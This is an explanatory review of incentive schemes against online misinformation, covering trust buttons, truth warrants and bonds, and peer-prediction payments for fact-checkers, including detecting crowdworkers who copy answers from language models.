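Globig and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model to examine how people reached their decisions. In this model, a person gathers evidence until the total reaches one of two limits. Reaching one limit means making the accurate choice (sharing a true post or skipping a false one), and reaching the other means making the inaccurate choice. The drift rate v is how strongly the evidence pulls towards the accurate choice. The distance a between the limits is how much evidence the person needs before deciding. If the person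 starts halfway between the limits, then

probability of the accurate choice = 1/(1 + e^(−av))

In the third experiment, the decision threshold, *a*, was about 2.2 in every group. The drift rate was 0.12 with trust feedback, 0.037 with likes and dislikes, and 0.006 with no feedback. The formula predicts accurate choices 57%, 52% and 50% of the time, close to the observed 55%, 52% and 50%. Trust feedback therefore seems to have made people give more weight to signs of accuracy rather than gather more evidence before deciding. The model cannot show whether they did so to earn trust or because the word "trust" reminded them to consider accuracy.

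In the reviews of the paper published by *eLife*, one reviewer pointed out that the model assumes behaviour stays the same throughout the session, although people are supposed to learn from the feedback. The reviewer also questioned why the starting point between the two limits was fixed. In reply, Globig and colleagues let the starting point vary and still found the difference in drift rate, but they did not model learning.

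That reviewer also noted that the study was not preregistered, so the researchers could have chosen their analyses after seeing the data. In response, they repeated the main analyses without political affiliation, which let them include the previously excluded participants who belonged to neither party, and got the same results. The replications also make it less likely that the main finding depended on a lucky choice of analysis.

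Another reviewer objected that people who saw only distrusts received them for both true and false posts, so they could not learn which was which. Globig and colleagues replied that false posts received more distrusts, and that people could learn from the number. The reviewer also asked why the posts omitted sources and other cues that users normally rely on, which the researchers left to future studies. Finally, the reviewer suggested testing people after the feedback had ended, as Ceylan and colleagues had done. The researchers preferred to mix feedback and decisions because real platforms do, but without a separate test, nobody knows whether the improvement outlasts the feedback.

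Two researchers from the habit-training experiment have since run their own tests of a trust button in simulations of Facebook. People who received trusts for accurate posts gradually shared more of them, even dull ones, and fewer interesting falsehoods. The effect was stronger after 80 posts than after 16, which suggests that people learned from the feedback and were not just responding to the word "trust". These experiments are unpublished, and the researchers' summary of them gives no sample sizes or percentages.

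### When falsehoods earn more likes

A trust button competes with a platform's other rewards. *Beyond belief* (Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer, 2022) reports a pilot study and three preregistered experiments, with 4,128 participants, in which people knowingly shared conspiracy theories to get likes and other reactions. Participants expected most conspiracy theories to attract more engagement than factual news. They valued accuracy, but were more willing to share a conspiracy theory when they expected enough extra engagement. In an earlier version of the paper, Ren and colleagues describe this as trading accuracy for social connection.

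The more a user gives up by sharing a true story instead of a false one, the more valuable trusts must be to make up the difference. For example, a user choosing between two stories might expect 30 likes for a conspiracy theory and 10 for a true story. If the user dislikes spreading falsehoods as much as losing 12 likes, the conspiracy theory is worth 18 likes to them, 8 more than the true story. If a trust is worth half a like, the true story must attract more than 16 extra trusts before the user prefers it.

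In Globig and colleagues' sharing experiments, people who saw trusts did not see likes, so nobody had to choose between the two. A real platform would probably keep its like button, and the researchers propose adding the new buttons alongside the existing ones. Their results may therefore overstate the effect of trust feedback on a platform where likes remain the main reward.

### Trust from one's own side

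Strategic users will look for ways to earn a reward without being more accurate. None of these experiments was designed to find out how, and some made such behavior less likely to appear. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, discarded participants who rated their own honesty below 7 out of 10. This is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it may also remove the people most willing to exploit the rules.

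Partisans can use a trust button to endorse false posts that help their own side. Van der Linden and colleagues note that extreme partisans may spread even clearly false claims to support their group or destabilise opponents, and pressing a trust button takes less effort than spreading a claim. In Globig and colleagues' first experiment, participants could react along party lines, but members of both parties still gave more trust to true posts than to false ones. However, they had little to gain by favouring their side, since their reactions could not help a post reach a larger audience or win an argument.

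The number of trusts a post gets also depends on the mix of followers. In Stein and colleagues' second study, participants paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy judged 51% of the false statements that suited their politics to be true, and 20% of those that didn't. For true statements, the figures were 63% and 33%. Suppose a user has 100 followers who press the trust button at these rates, and 80 of them share the user's politics. A false post that suits the user's side would get 41 trusts from allies and 4 from opponents, or 45 in total. A true post that suits the other side would get 26 and 13, or 39 in total. With 50 followers on each side, the false post would get 36 trusts and the true one 48.

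Globig and colleagues showed everyone reactions from a politically balanced group, and in their third experiment they used only 40 posts that both parties had trusted about equally. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the buttons, but few users have such a balanced audience. In the unpublished experiments, participants used the trust button in a less partisan way than the like button, and they were three times as likely to trust accurate posts as inaccurate ones even when the content went against their politics. If real followers do the same, the example above is too pessimistic.

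### Vote rings

Users could also agree to trust each other's posts, or open extra accounts to do so. In Globig and colleagues' first experiment, the average true post collected about 40 trusts and the average false one about 19. A ring of 22 accounts that always trust each other's posts would add 21 trusts to each post, enough to give an average false post about as many as an average true one. The ring would matter less for a post that thousands of people rate, but most posts never reach that many people.

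None of the experiments allowed vote rings, in which accounts agree to support each other's posts. Globig and colleagues used reactions recorded in advance, while the Ceylan and Kapoor teams awarded points, money or followers according to their own lists of true and false posts. A platform could ignore votes from accounts that always support each other, but it would sometimes ignore votes from genuine friends too.

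### Safe and trivial truths

In the experiments with training rewards, payments and trust buttons described above, the researchers supplied the posts and participants chose only whether to share them. On a real platform, someone who earns money for every true post can write posts stating undisputed facts that nobody needs, such as the boiling point of water or yesterday's football scores.

Suppose a platform pays 10 cents per true post. As in the first section's example, checking a claim takes ten minutes, which the user values at $2, and the result is worth $10 to the user's followers. A trivial post takes ten seconds, which the user values at about 3 cents, and is worth nothing to followers.

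| One hour spent on | Posts | Payment | Value to followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked claims | 6 | $0.60 | $60 |
| Trivial truths | 360 | $36 | $0 |

The user loses $1.90 on each checked claim and gains about 7 cents on each trivial post. Raising the payment above $2 would make checking worthwhile, but an hour of trivial posts would then earn more than $720. Limiting users to six paid posts a day would save money, but they could reach that limit in a minute with trivial posts. Penalizing false posts would not help, since every trivial post is true.

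The platform would have to reward usefulness as well as truth, and someone would have to judge usefulness. Measuring it by views would be easy but would bring back the reward for attention that the scheme was meant to counter. Paying people to evaluate posts raises similar problems.

### Payment and the wish to be honest

Most people say they care about accuracy, but paying them for it may weaken that motive. If users come to see accurate sharing as paid work, they may be less careful after the payments stop than they were before the payments began. In the Haifa day-care study, parents similarly continued to arrive late after the fine for lateness ended.

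Only Ceylan and colleagues' experiment could have detected a loss of motivation, because it included decisions after the rewards had ended. The people it had rewarded for accuracy remained more discerning than the control group and valued truthful sharing just as highly as that group did. That is evidence against a large immediate loss of motivation, but the rewards were only points and the test took place in the same session. Kapoor and colleagues began with a day without incentives but never removed the incentives after introducing them. A better test would be to pay users for several weeks, stop, and then compare them with users who were never paid.

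## Staking money on a claim: truth warrants, bounties and bonds

With a truth warrant, an author stakes their own money on a post being true. Honest authors get the money back, so they cost the platform nothing, and judges review only claims that someone disputes. Paying people for every true post is more expensive, because somebody has to check each one and many will be trivial.

Staking money on a claim is older than social media. In the 19th century, the makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball offered £100 to anyone who used it and still caught influenza, and they deposited £1,000 in a bank to cover the payments. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, the law professor Yonathan Arbel has called this advertisement the first truth bounty.

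### From stake to payout

Most versions have five steps. The author stakes money, usually by leaving it in escrow with a third party. The platform publishes the post with a label showing the stake. For a set period, anyone can challenge the claim by paying a fee or staking money too. A fact-checker, arbitrator or jury then decides whether a challenged claim is false. If it is, the challenger gets the stake, and otherwise the author gets it back.

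Van Alstyne (2020), in *Proposal: A Market for Truth to Address False Ads on Social Media*, designed such a scheme for political advertising. The challenger pays a nonrefundable fee that covers an independent fact-check. If nobody challenges the advertisement, the advertiser recovers the pledge after about 30 days. Ideally, the pledge equals the harm the advertisement would do if it were false. So that the platform doesn't judge advertisements, one body would define a false advertisement and another would apply the definition. The platform would only collect and pay out the money.

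Arbel and Gilbert (2024), in *Truth Bounties*, extend the idea to newspapers and ordinary people, with private arbitrators as judges. Readers would see whether anyone had challenged a claim and who had won. Harper and Bambauer (2026), in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, quote details from the proposal, including a challenge period of perhaps a year and a fee of a few per cent of the bounty.

*A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes "veracity bonds", under which challengers risk much more. A challenger must match the author's bond, and a randomly drawn jury decides who loses. The winner, the jurors and the system's operator share the loser's bond. Posts with larger bonds might also appear higher in feeds and search results.

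Under Margolin and Wang's attestation scheme, a post reaches only the author's followers unless the author declares that it contains no misinformation. If the author does so, other users can reshare the post with one click and the platform can recommend it to strangers. The author puts up no money in advance but accepts liability for any harm, which could mean paying compensation or, in extreme cases, facing prosecution. The platform must know who its attesters are, but people who never attest can remain anonymous. Because evidence against a post may emerge years later, users engaged in propagation hunting (seeking wide reach for their posts) would never learn that a post was safe from liability.

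| Scheme | What the author risks | What a challenger pays | Judge | Time for challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Alstyne's market for truth | Money in escrow | The cost of a fact-check | Independent fact-checker or panel | About 30 days |
| Arbel and Gilbert's truth bounties | Money in escrow, or an insurer's money | A few per cent of the bounty | Private arbitrators | Perhaps a year |
| Barbosa and colleagues' veracity bonds | A bond | A bond of the same size | Random jury | Undecided |
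| Margolin and Wang's attestation | Legal liability | For lawmakers to decide | For lawmakers to decide | No fixed end |

### When the label means something

A warrant is informative only if honest authors are more willing to offer one than liars are. Suppose that warranting a post brings its author an extra gain g, in readers or credibility, and requires a stake S. Let c be the probability that someone successfully challenges a false claim, and w the probability that someone successfully challenges a true one. An author who believes the claim is true with probability q warrants it if

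g > [(1 − q)c + qw]S

The right-hand side has the same form as the expected fine in the earlier sharing rule, but authors who find the risk too high can still publish the post without a warrant.

With g = 2, S = 10, c = 0.5 and w = 0.02, authors warrant only claims they consider more than 62.5% likely to be true. If c falls to 0.1, warranting a known falsehood has an expected loss of only 1, which is less than the gain of 2. Authors then warrant every claim, and the label no longer helps readers tell true claims from false ones. The stake must be above g/c to deter liars and below g/w to keep honest authors participating. That range is 4 to 100 when c is 0.5 and 20 to 100 when c is 0.1.

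The gain may partly correct itself. If readers notice that liars also use the label, they trust it less and g falls. With c at 0.1, liars stop warranting once g drops below 1, so the label becomes informative again and trust recovers. Some liars will probably still use the label, and readers will only partly trust it. This correction fails if g comes from extra reach that the platform grants automatically, as under attestation.

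Van Alstyne argues that a guarantee costs an honest advertiser nothing, so refusing to give one is a sign of lying. This argument holds only if judges never make mistakes (w = 0) and tying up money is free. In the example, warranting a known truth costs 0.2 on average, so a cautious author might reasonably decline.

The chance of a successful challenge depends on whether challengers detect the false claim and whether the jury rules correctly. *Decentralized Curation* (Tunçer, 2026) assumes five jurors who are each right 80% of the time, so that a majority is right 94% of the time. It also assumes that a liar who loses a challenge loses both the stake and the gain from the lie. To deter lying, the stake must then be about 20 times the gain if challengers detect 5% of false claims, 9.6 times if they detect 10%, twice if they detect 35% and 0.3 times if they detect 80%. Nobody has measured the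 detection rate in a working system.

Challengers also need a reason to look for false claims. In Tunçer's model, searching pays only if the share of warranted claims that are false exceeds

cost of examining a claim / (chance of recognising a false one × average winnings)

For example, if checking a claim costs $2 and exposes half of the false ones, and each false claim exposed wins the checker $8 on average, checking is profitable only when more than half of warranted claims are false. If the average winnings were $80, the threshold would fall to 5%.

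A warrant system can therefore undermine itself by succeeding, because once false claims become rare, challengers stop looking and lying becomes profitable again, much as in the inspection game. Tunçer expects this to produce cycles, which journalists and campaigners might dampen because they have other reasons to expose falsehoods.

### Warrants on an experimental feed

Nichols tested a simplified version of warrants in three experiments with 5,277 participants. In the first, 1,490 social media users each saw 20 headlines, half of them false. To imitate a platform that rewards attention, Nichols paid them 5 cents for sharing a headline that earlier raters had found interesting and deducted 5 cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true.

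One group could only share or skip each headline. Another could also choose "Warrant as true and Share" at no cost. The remaining participants earned another 10 cents for warranting a true headline and lost 10 cents for warranting a false one. The third experiment, in which 1,784 people each saw 16 headlines, dropped the free warrants and added a group that earned nothing for sharing. The approximate sharing rates in the table are calculated from the differences and ratios that Nichols reports.

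| Experiment and group | True shared | False shared | Discernment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: paid for interest | 34% | 44% | −10 |
| First: paid for interest, free warrants | 45% | 44% | 0 |
| First: paid for interest, costly warrants | 58% | 36% | 23 |
| Third: unpaid | 32% | 24% | 7 |
| Third: paid for interest | 36% | 51% | −16 |
| Third: paid for interest, costly warrants | 59% | 40% | 19 |

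In the first experiment, costly warrants raised the sharing of true claims by 24 points and cut the sharing of false ones by 8, compared with the feed that paid only for interest. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans improved about as much as moderates.

Compared with the unpaid group, paying for interest raised false sharing by 27 points. Warrants undid less than half of that increase, so false sharing remained about 16 points above the unpaid level. This is not surprising, because participants could still earn 5 cents by sharing an interesting falsehood without a warrant. A platform that adds warrants but keeps paying for attention might have more false sharing than one that does neither.

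The payments also differed from those in the proposals. An honest author in Van Alstyne's scheme gets back only the pledge, but Nichols's participants earned 10 cents for each true headline they warranted. The experiment therefore tested a reward and a penalty together. Some of the large rise in sharing of true headlines probably came from the reward, since rewards alone had a similar effect in the habit-training experiment.

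Free warrants raised the sharing of true content by 10 points but had no detectable effect on the sharing of false content. A compulsory declaration may do more. In *Self-certification*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024) told some participants that they could share only posts they believed were true. Scimex's *How do we convince people to stop sharing misinformation on social media?* reports that these participants shared less misinformation than either those who only had to say whether they believed a post or those who saw no prompt. Harper and Bambauer add that compulsory certification slightly reduces the sharing of true posts.

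Nichols also found signs that costly warrants affected what people shared without a warrant. Participants offered costly warrants shared an average of 1.40 of the five interesting false headlines without one, compared with 1.95 for those offered free warrants, although both groups earned 5 cents for doing so. Nichols suggests that stakes may strengthen the preference for accuracy. Another possible explanation is that some participants misunderstood the rules and thought any false share would cost them money. Only 83% of those offered costly warrants answered both questions about the rules correctly, compared with 97% of those offered free ones.

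In the experiments, a computer settled every warrant from a prepared list of true and false headlines, with no challengers, fees or juries. In the formula, this means c was 1 and w was 0, the best possible conditions for a warrant. The results show that many people respond sensibly to stakes under those conditions, but they don't show whether a real system could come close to them.

### What readers make of a warrant

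In Nichols's second experiment, 2,003 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. Some headlines had a label showing that an earlier participant had shared them, with or without a warrant. Every headline in the pool, including the false ones, had been warranted by at least one person.

When readers knew that the sharer had risked money, a warrant raised the average rating of true headlines by 0.36 and of false ones by 0.29, so the gap between them widened by only 0.07. Free warrants raised ratings by 0.15 for true headlines and 0.30 for false ones, which narrowed the gap. Warrants thus mostly raise belief in headlines whether they are true or false, and their value depends on keeping them off false claims.

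In the third experiment, people rated headlines after using warrants themselves. Costly warrants again made true headlines more believable, by 0.29, but had no detectable effect on false ones. Nichols thinks experience with warrants may have taught people to read them more carefully. The comparison between the two experiments is uncertain because the headlines differed and each person rated only 12. Warrants did not detectably change the beliefs of the strongest partisans in either experiment.

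Readers who knew about costly warrants rated a headline that someone had shared without a warrant about as accurate as a headline with no label. This gives little support to the idea that readers will distrust authors who refuse to pledge. If real audiences behave the same way, a liar who avoids warrants misses out on a boost in credibility but suffers no penalty.

### Warrants in a marketplace

Warrants could also cover advertisements for goods. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports an online game in which 250 Americans shopped for up to seven rounds. In each round, seven computer-controlled sellers advertised all their products as high quality. A high-quality product was worth 14 to the buyer and a low-quality one 6. Both normally cost 10, and buyers learned the quality only after paying.

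All buyers could see the sellers' ratings. For half of the buyers, sellers could also offer a warrant, which raised the price to 12 and let a cheated buyer pay a small fee to claim 8. The computer ruled on every claim without error.

Leaving aside the fee, a warranted product was worth a net 2 to the buyer whether it was good (14 − 12) or bad (6 − 12 + 8). An unwarranted one was worth 4 if good and −4 if bad. Paying for a warrant therefore made sense only for buyers less than 75% sure the product was good.

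Warranted products sold 0.31 more units per round than unwarranted ones, while each additional point in a seller's net rating was associated with 0.16 more. The paper describes warrants as nearly twice as valuable as ratings, but if a point is one thumbs-up, two more thumbs-ups would be associated with about the same increase in sales as a warrant. Warrants may help new sellers most, since new sellers have no ratings yet. Warranted products also had their first sale 3.3 rounds sooner than unwarranted ones.

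However, total sales were 11.4% lower in the market with warrants, and buyers were worse off. The paper attributes this to the higher price, which buyers had no extra money to pay. Some buyers also filed claims against good products and lost the fee.

The stake was too small to make lying unprofitable. A seller who warranted a bad product received 12, paid 2 to make it and 8 to the buyer, and kept 2. By the paper's rule, the stake should have exceeded the seller's profit from cheating, which was 10 at the higher price. If only half of cheated buyers made a claim, the stake would have had to exceed 20. Lying under a warrant still earned less than an honest warranted sale, which earned 6, but selling a bad product without a warrant earned more than either, at 8.

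The sellers were programs following set strategies, so the experiment shows how buyers respond to warrants but not whether warrants make sellers more honest. The draft paper reports fewer false claims in the market with warrants, but includes a note that this result still needs statistical testing.

### Rich and poor authors

A poor author may be unable to warrant a claim they know is true. Someone who borrows a stake of 10 for a year at 30% interest pays 3, more than the gain of 2 in the earlier example. Borrowing it for 30 days costs 0.25, but the shorter period gives challengers less time to find evidence. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme could favour wealthier creators, especially if larger bonds buy more prominent positions. They argue that creators are risking the money rather than spending it, and that a large bond attracts more scrutiny.

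Insurance could reduce the inequality. Michael Gilbert, Arbel's co-author, suggests that a newspaper could pay an insurer to cover its bounties. Van Alstyne suggests that a politician with little money could have a message checked in advance and let investors underwrite the pledge.

If premiums match the risk, insurance also preserves authors' incentive to be accurate. With the earlier values of S, c and w, an author whose claims are true 95% of the time would pay 0.44 per claim. One whose claims are true 60% of the time would pay 2.12, more than the 2 gained by warranting. An insurer that charged both the same would subsidise the careless author.

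Rich propagandists may regard a lost stake as an advertising expense. As with a flat fine, a stake large enough to deter them may be too large for honest authors who gain little. Van Alstyne would raise the stake until the lying stops and let the injured party spend the forfeited money on undoing the damage. Nichols proposes a stake proportional to audience size, which would keep it small for authors with few readers.

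Politicians and celebrities with millions of followers can reach them without a warrant, and Margolin and Wang concede that attestation would not stop such people from spreading falsehoods. They argue that journalists could at least report a politician's refusal to stand behind a claim, and that celebrities would find fewer false posts to reshare. The first argument again depends on audiences caring about the refusal.

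With attestation, poor authors do not have to put up money in advance, but the penalty is limited to what a court can collect. An anonymous operator in another country may have no assets the court can reach, whereas money in escrow is already available to pay the penalty.

### Nuisance challenges

The price of a challenge determines how sure a challenger must be that a claim is false before they can expect to profit. Suppose the stake is 10, the judge is always right and a successful challenger receives the whole stake. With a fee of 0.5, challenging is profitable on average if the claim is more than 5% likely to be false. If a losing challenger instead forfeits a quarter of the stake, as in Tunçer's design (ignoring its other fees), the threshold is 20%. If the challenger must match the stake, the threshold is 50%.

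When judges make mistakes, low fees can encourage people to challenge true claims. If judges wrongly reject 6% of true claims, challenging one wins 0.6 on average and costs 0.5, so people could make money by challenging everything. Honest authors would then lose 6% of their stakes, and w in the formula would be 0.06 instead of 0.02.

A matching bond makes such indiscriminate challenges unprofitable, but it also protects rich liars. Even with good evidence, few people could match a $100,000 pledge unless they pooled their money. A fixed fee, like the one Van Alstyne proposes, avoids this problem because it depends on the cost of the check, not the size of the pledge.

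Repeated challenges also raise the risk that a true claim is wrongly rejected. Barbosa and colleagues would put challengers in a random queue and let the next one try whenever a challenge fails. If each jury has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim, the chance that one of five challenges succeeds is 23%. The claim's author would receive part of each losing challenger's bond, which offsets some of the risk.

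### Systems with few users

Truth warrants need authors, challengers and readers at the same time. Arbel and Gilbert founded a nonprofit called Pledged to run truth bounties, and Gilbert compares starting such a system to a chicken-and-egg problem. It might be cheap to run once established, but people have to use it before they know or trust it.

Truth Post, a system that went live in 2023, let authors back articles with bonds on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. By April 2026 it had recorded 16 outside transactions. These included five article postings, but there was no visible challenge. Tunçer calls the launch unsuccessful and says he cannot identify a single cause from the record. Truth Post lacked many of the features he now proposes, so it is weak evidence against the broader idea, but it shows that a working payment system does not by itself attract challengers.

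The lack of a challenge is weak evidence that a claim is true when few people have looked at it. Barbosa and colleagues point out that a claim may go unchallenged because it is plainly true, too trivial to bother with, or unseen by anyone able to judge it. Tunçer's design gives each claim a confidence score equal to its bond multiplied by the time it has stood. An obscure lie could earn a high score this way, so Tunçer treats a claim that has survived a challenge as better supported than one nobody has challenged.

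A betting market on a claim would not need the claim's author to take part. Harper and Bambauer describe a proposal by Enrique Guerra-Pujol for a market in which people bet on whether conspiracy theories are true, and prices reflect the bettors' combined judgement. But in *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* (2026), they warn that markets with few traders are easy to manipulate and offer too little money to attract people with valuable information. A congressional staffer, for example, would not expose a corrupt boss for $10,000 if it meant losing the job.

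They also doubt that enough people want accurate news to sustain any such market. Gilbert agrees that truth bounties cannot help people who only want to hear what they already believe, but expects the bounties to help readers who cannot tell good sources from bad.

### Claims that are hard to judge

Many political claims are neither simply true nor simply false. Harper and Bambauer give the example of the claim that cancer deaths are rising, which is true in absolute terms but not after adjusting for age. "Democracy is doomed" may mean a great deal to a political group without asserting anything a judge could test. News stories also change as reporters learn more, so it is unclear which version a bounty covers.

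Van Alstyne would return half of the pledge for a half-truth. His example is an advertisement whose every statement about Joe Biden and a Ukrainian prosecutor was roughly accurate, but which implied the opposite of what Biden had tried to do. The refund makes the scheme fairer but weakens deterrence. With g = 2, c = 0.5 and a pledge of 7, a liar would not warrant a lie because the expected loss of 3.5 exceeds g, but would warrant a half-truth because the expected loss falls to 1.75.

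Tunçer's design lets a challenger win by showing that a claim is too vague to test. That would keep authors from warranting slogans, though judges could disagree about what counts as vague. Voluntary warrants also let authors mark some posts as statements of fact and leave the rest as opinion, but authors would mostly warrant safe claims. The *Chicago Tribune* could have warranted its accurate headline about the vaccinated doctor's death, and a warrant might have made the headline's misleading implication more convincing.

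Verdicts can also become outdated. Barbosa and colleagues give the example of past advice to avoid all fats, which nutrition scientists have since revised. They would let juries reconsider a case when new evidence appears. An author who had lost a bond would presumably want it back, but the challenger and jurors may have already spent it.

### Who chooses the judges

Harper and Bambauer note that retired judges would be credible but expensive, while many people already distrust experts. Whoever rules on the claims would also become a target for pressure. Van Alstyne suggests using established fact-checkers or a panel drawn from viewers of Fox News and CNN. Nichols favours random juries with a mix of political views, citing research in which groups of ordinary people judged accuracy about as well as experts.

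Random selection protects well against small conspiracies. Barbosa and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that colluders form a majority of the jury:

exp[−2n(½ − p)²]

Here n is the number of jurors and p is the share of the pool that is colluding. With 21 jurors and 10% of the pool colluding, the upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict is about 0.1%. If 40% of the pool would vote the wrong way, the actual chance is about 17%. If more than half would, a larger jury makes a wrong verdict more likely. These voters may be colluding, or they may sincerely share a mistaken belief.

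The experiments by Stein and colleagues on partisan statements suggest how serious this could be. Suppose a platform draws 21 jurors from a pool split evenly between the two sides, and they accept statements at the same rates as the participants who earned a flat fee. The jury would reject a false statement 92% of the time and a true one 57% of the time. Balancing the jury politically does not help, because people on both sides were too doubtful of unfamiliar true statements.

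Jurors should do better than those participants, who had no evidence, because they would have arguments and sources from both sides. But they would need to read that evidence, and someone has to pay for the effort.

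## Paying people to check facts when the answer is unknown

The simplest way to pay for fact-checking is to give a bonus for each correct verdict, but the platform can only do this if it already knows the answer, as researchers do in experiments.

### Bonuses when the payer knows the answer

In *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online*, Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues (2024) asked 3,999 people in the UK to rate the scientific validity of one Facebook post. They scored the ratings for accuracy from 1 to 6, where random answers average 3.5. Participants with no incentive scored 3.87, and those who could double their fee by judging correctly scored 4.22. Telling people that about 7 in 10 earlier participants had judged correctly raised the score to 4.01. Telling them that their rating would help later participants made no significant difference.

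Only the bonus was associated with more use of outside sources. With it, the share of people who reported using a search engine to compare sources rose by 4 percentage points, though 85% of those offered the bonus still reported no such search. In an earlier experiment, *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (2022), pay also led people to search outside the study page more often and for longer. A pop-up with fact-checking tips increased the use of checking techniques even more than pay did, and tips cost nothing per answer.

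Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, found no benefit from bonuses. They showed 662 Americans 18 news items that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated entirely true or entirely false. Everyone earned $3, and some also earned 20 cents per correct answer. Some could press a button up to nine times to reveal whether an item was true.

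| | Correct without bonus | Correct with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No button | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| Button | 72.1% | 72.5% |

People with the button looked up about 40% of the items whether or not they could earn a bonus. They averaged 72% correct, which is what they would score if they got all of those items right and 54% of the others. A bonus of $1 per answer in a follow-up experiment worked no better.

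The two studies may conflict because they gave people different amounts of time. Bodishtianu and colleagues allowed at most two and a half minutes per item to answer seven questions, whereas Ronzani and colleagues let people take as long as they liked over a single post. People with the button were also already using about seven of their nine lookups, which left little room for an increase. The size of the bonus does not explain the conflict, since 18 bonuses of 20 cents would also have more than doubled the fee.

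Bodishtianu and colleagues also found that people were less likely to look up news they had heard before. To test whether familiarity was the cause, they invited 111 participants back more than a year later and showed them nine of the old items and nine new ones. Repetition reduced lookups by about 15 percentage points. But the researchers had revealed the answers at the end of the original experiment, so some people may have remembered them.

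### Why paying for agreement fails

When nobody knows the answer, a platform can compare checkers' verdicts with one another. The obvious rule, paying two checkers whenever they agree, lets them earn more by always answering "true" without reading anything than by checking the posts. If each checker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of posts. If both always answer "true", they agree on every post.

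The rule can fail even when one of the two checkers is honest. In the earlier hypothetical feed, where 2% of posts are false, an honest checker with 90% accuracy calls 88% of posts true, so a partner who always answers "true" agrees with them more often than another honest checker would. A checker who judges a post false should expect an honest partner to call it true 78% of the time, because most "false" verdicts on this feed are mistakes. The rule therefore discourages people from reporting the falsehoods that the platform wants to find.

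### Subtracting agreement that takes no work

Peer prediction methods pay people for honest reports by comparing their reports with other people's. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes one for checkers who each rate several posts. Two checkers each earn 1 if they agree about a post they both rated. The platform then picks one post that only the first checker rated and one that only the second rated, and subtracts 1 if those two verdicts match. Verdicts on unrelated posts match only through habit or chance, so the subtraction removes the reward for agreement that takes no work.

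Suppose 80% of posts are true. A checker with 90% accuracy calls 74% of them true (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Two such checkers give matching verdicts on different posts 61.5% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), so their average payment is 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205. Two who always answer "true" earn 1 − 1 = 0, and so do two who toss coins. For accuracy a and a share t of true posts, honest checkers earn an average of

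2(2a − 1)² × t(1 − t)

(The paper's simplified formula omits the factor of 2, which does not affect the argument.)

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest checking is stable under this rule, and that no other stable outcome pays checkers more. They assume that there are only two possible verdicts, that checkers do not know who their partners are, and that someone who makes no effort can only guess.

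The rule becomes expensive when falsehoods are rare. Suppose checking a post takes 50 cents' worth of effort. If 80% of posts are true, the platform must pay at least $2.44 per point to cover that effort. If 98% are true, honest checkers average only 0.025 points per post, and the minimum rises to about $20 per point. The average payment is still 50 cents, but a checker could lose $20 on a single post. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score so that nobody owes money, but the platform would then pay about $20 per post even to people who never read the posts. The platform would do better to settle accounts after many posts, when gains and losses partly cancel, or to send checkers only suspicious posts, where falsehoods are more common.

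### A shared cue

Even with the subtraction, checkers can still earn a reward by following a shared rule of thumb. Suppose half of all posts come from left-leaning outlets and half from right-leaning ones, and two checkers both call every post from one side true and every post from the other false. They agree on every post they both rate, and their verdicts on different posts match half the time, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two checkers who never made a mistake would earn only 0.32.

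Partisans could end up judging stories by the outlet's politics without any conspiracy. If an outlet's politics reveals nothing about its accuracy, an honest checker and a partner who follows this cue each earn 0 on average. Honest checking therefore pays better until more than 29% of potential partners follow the cue. Beyond that point, following the cue pays better, even before counting the effort it saves.

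In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that if a payment rule uses only people's reports and has no advance knowledge of how their impressions are related, there will be situations in which everyone earns more by reporting something easy to see than a careful judgment. For example, a student grading an essay can go by its length, and a restaurant reviewer by the decor.

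A platform that knows the cue can correct for it. In this example, when it compares verdicts on different posts, it could use only posts from outlets on the same side. People who follow the cue would then give matching verdicts on different posts every time and earn nothing. The table assumes that 80% of each side's posts are true.

| What both checkers do | Paid for agreement | With subtraction | With subtraction within each side |
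|---|---|---|---|
| Check with 90% accuracy | 0.82 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Check without mistakes | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Always answer "true" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust only one side's outlets | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

X takes another approach with its volunteer Community Notes, which mainly count agreement between people who usually disagree. Neither approach helps against a cue that both sides share and the platform has not anticipated.

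### Answers copied from language models

Checkers who consult the same language model also share a cue, so they will agree even about its mistakes. Paying a fixed amount per answer encourages copying, just as paying for every true post encourages trivial ones. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to cheat when summarising texts.

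The proposed remedy is for the employer to put the same questions to a model, then compare workers' answers to different questions only where the model gave the same answer to both. Workers who copy from a model then match on different questions about as often as on the same question, so they earn close to nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real sets of human ratings after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. They measured how often a genuine worker scored higher than a cheater. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers, genuine workers scored higher 85% of the time with the new score and 70% with a similar, older score that didn't account for GPT-4's answers. In the worst tenth of trials, the older score put genuine workers ahead 43% of the time or less, which is worse than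 guessing. On three tasks rating offensive comments, the new score was only 1 to 2 percentage points better.

The method does not reliably catch people who do the work and then mix in the model's answers. It also assumes that human judgement is the right standard. That is reasonable when judging whether a comment is offensive, but a current model may judge many factual claims better than a hurried worker does, in which case the platform could use the model instead.

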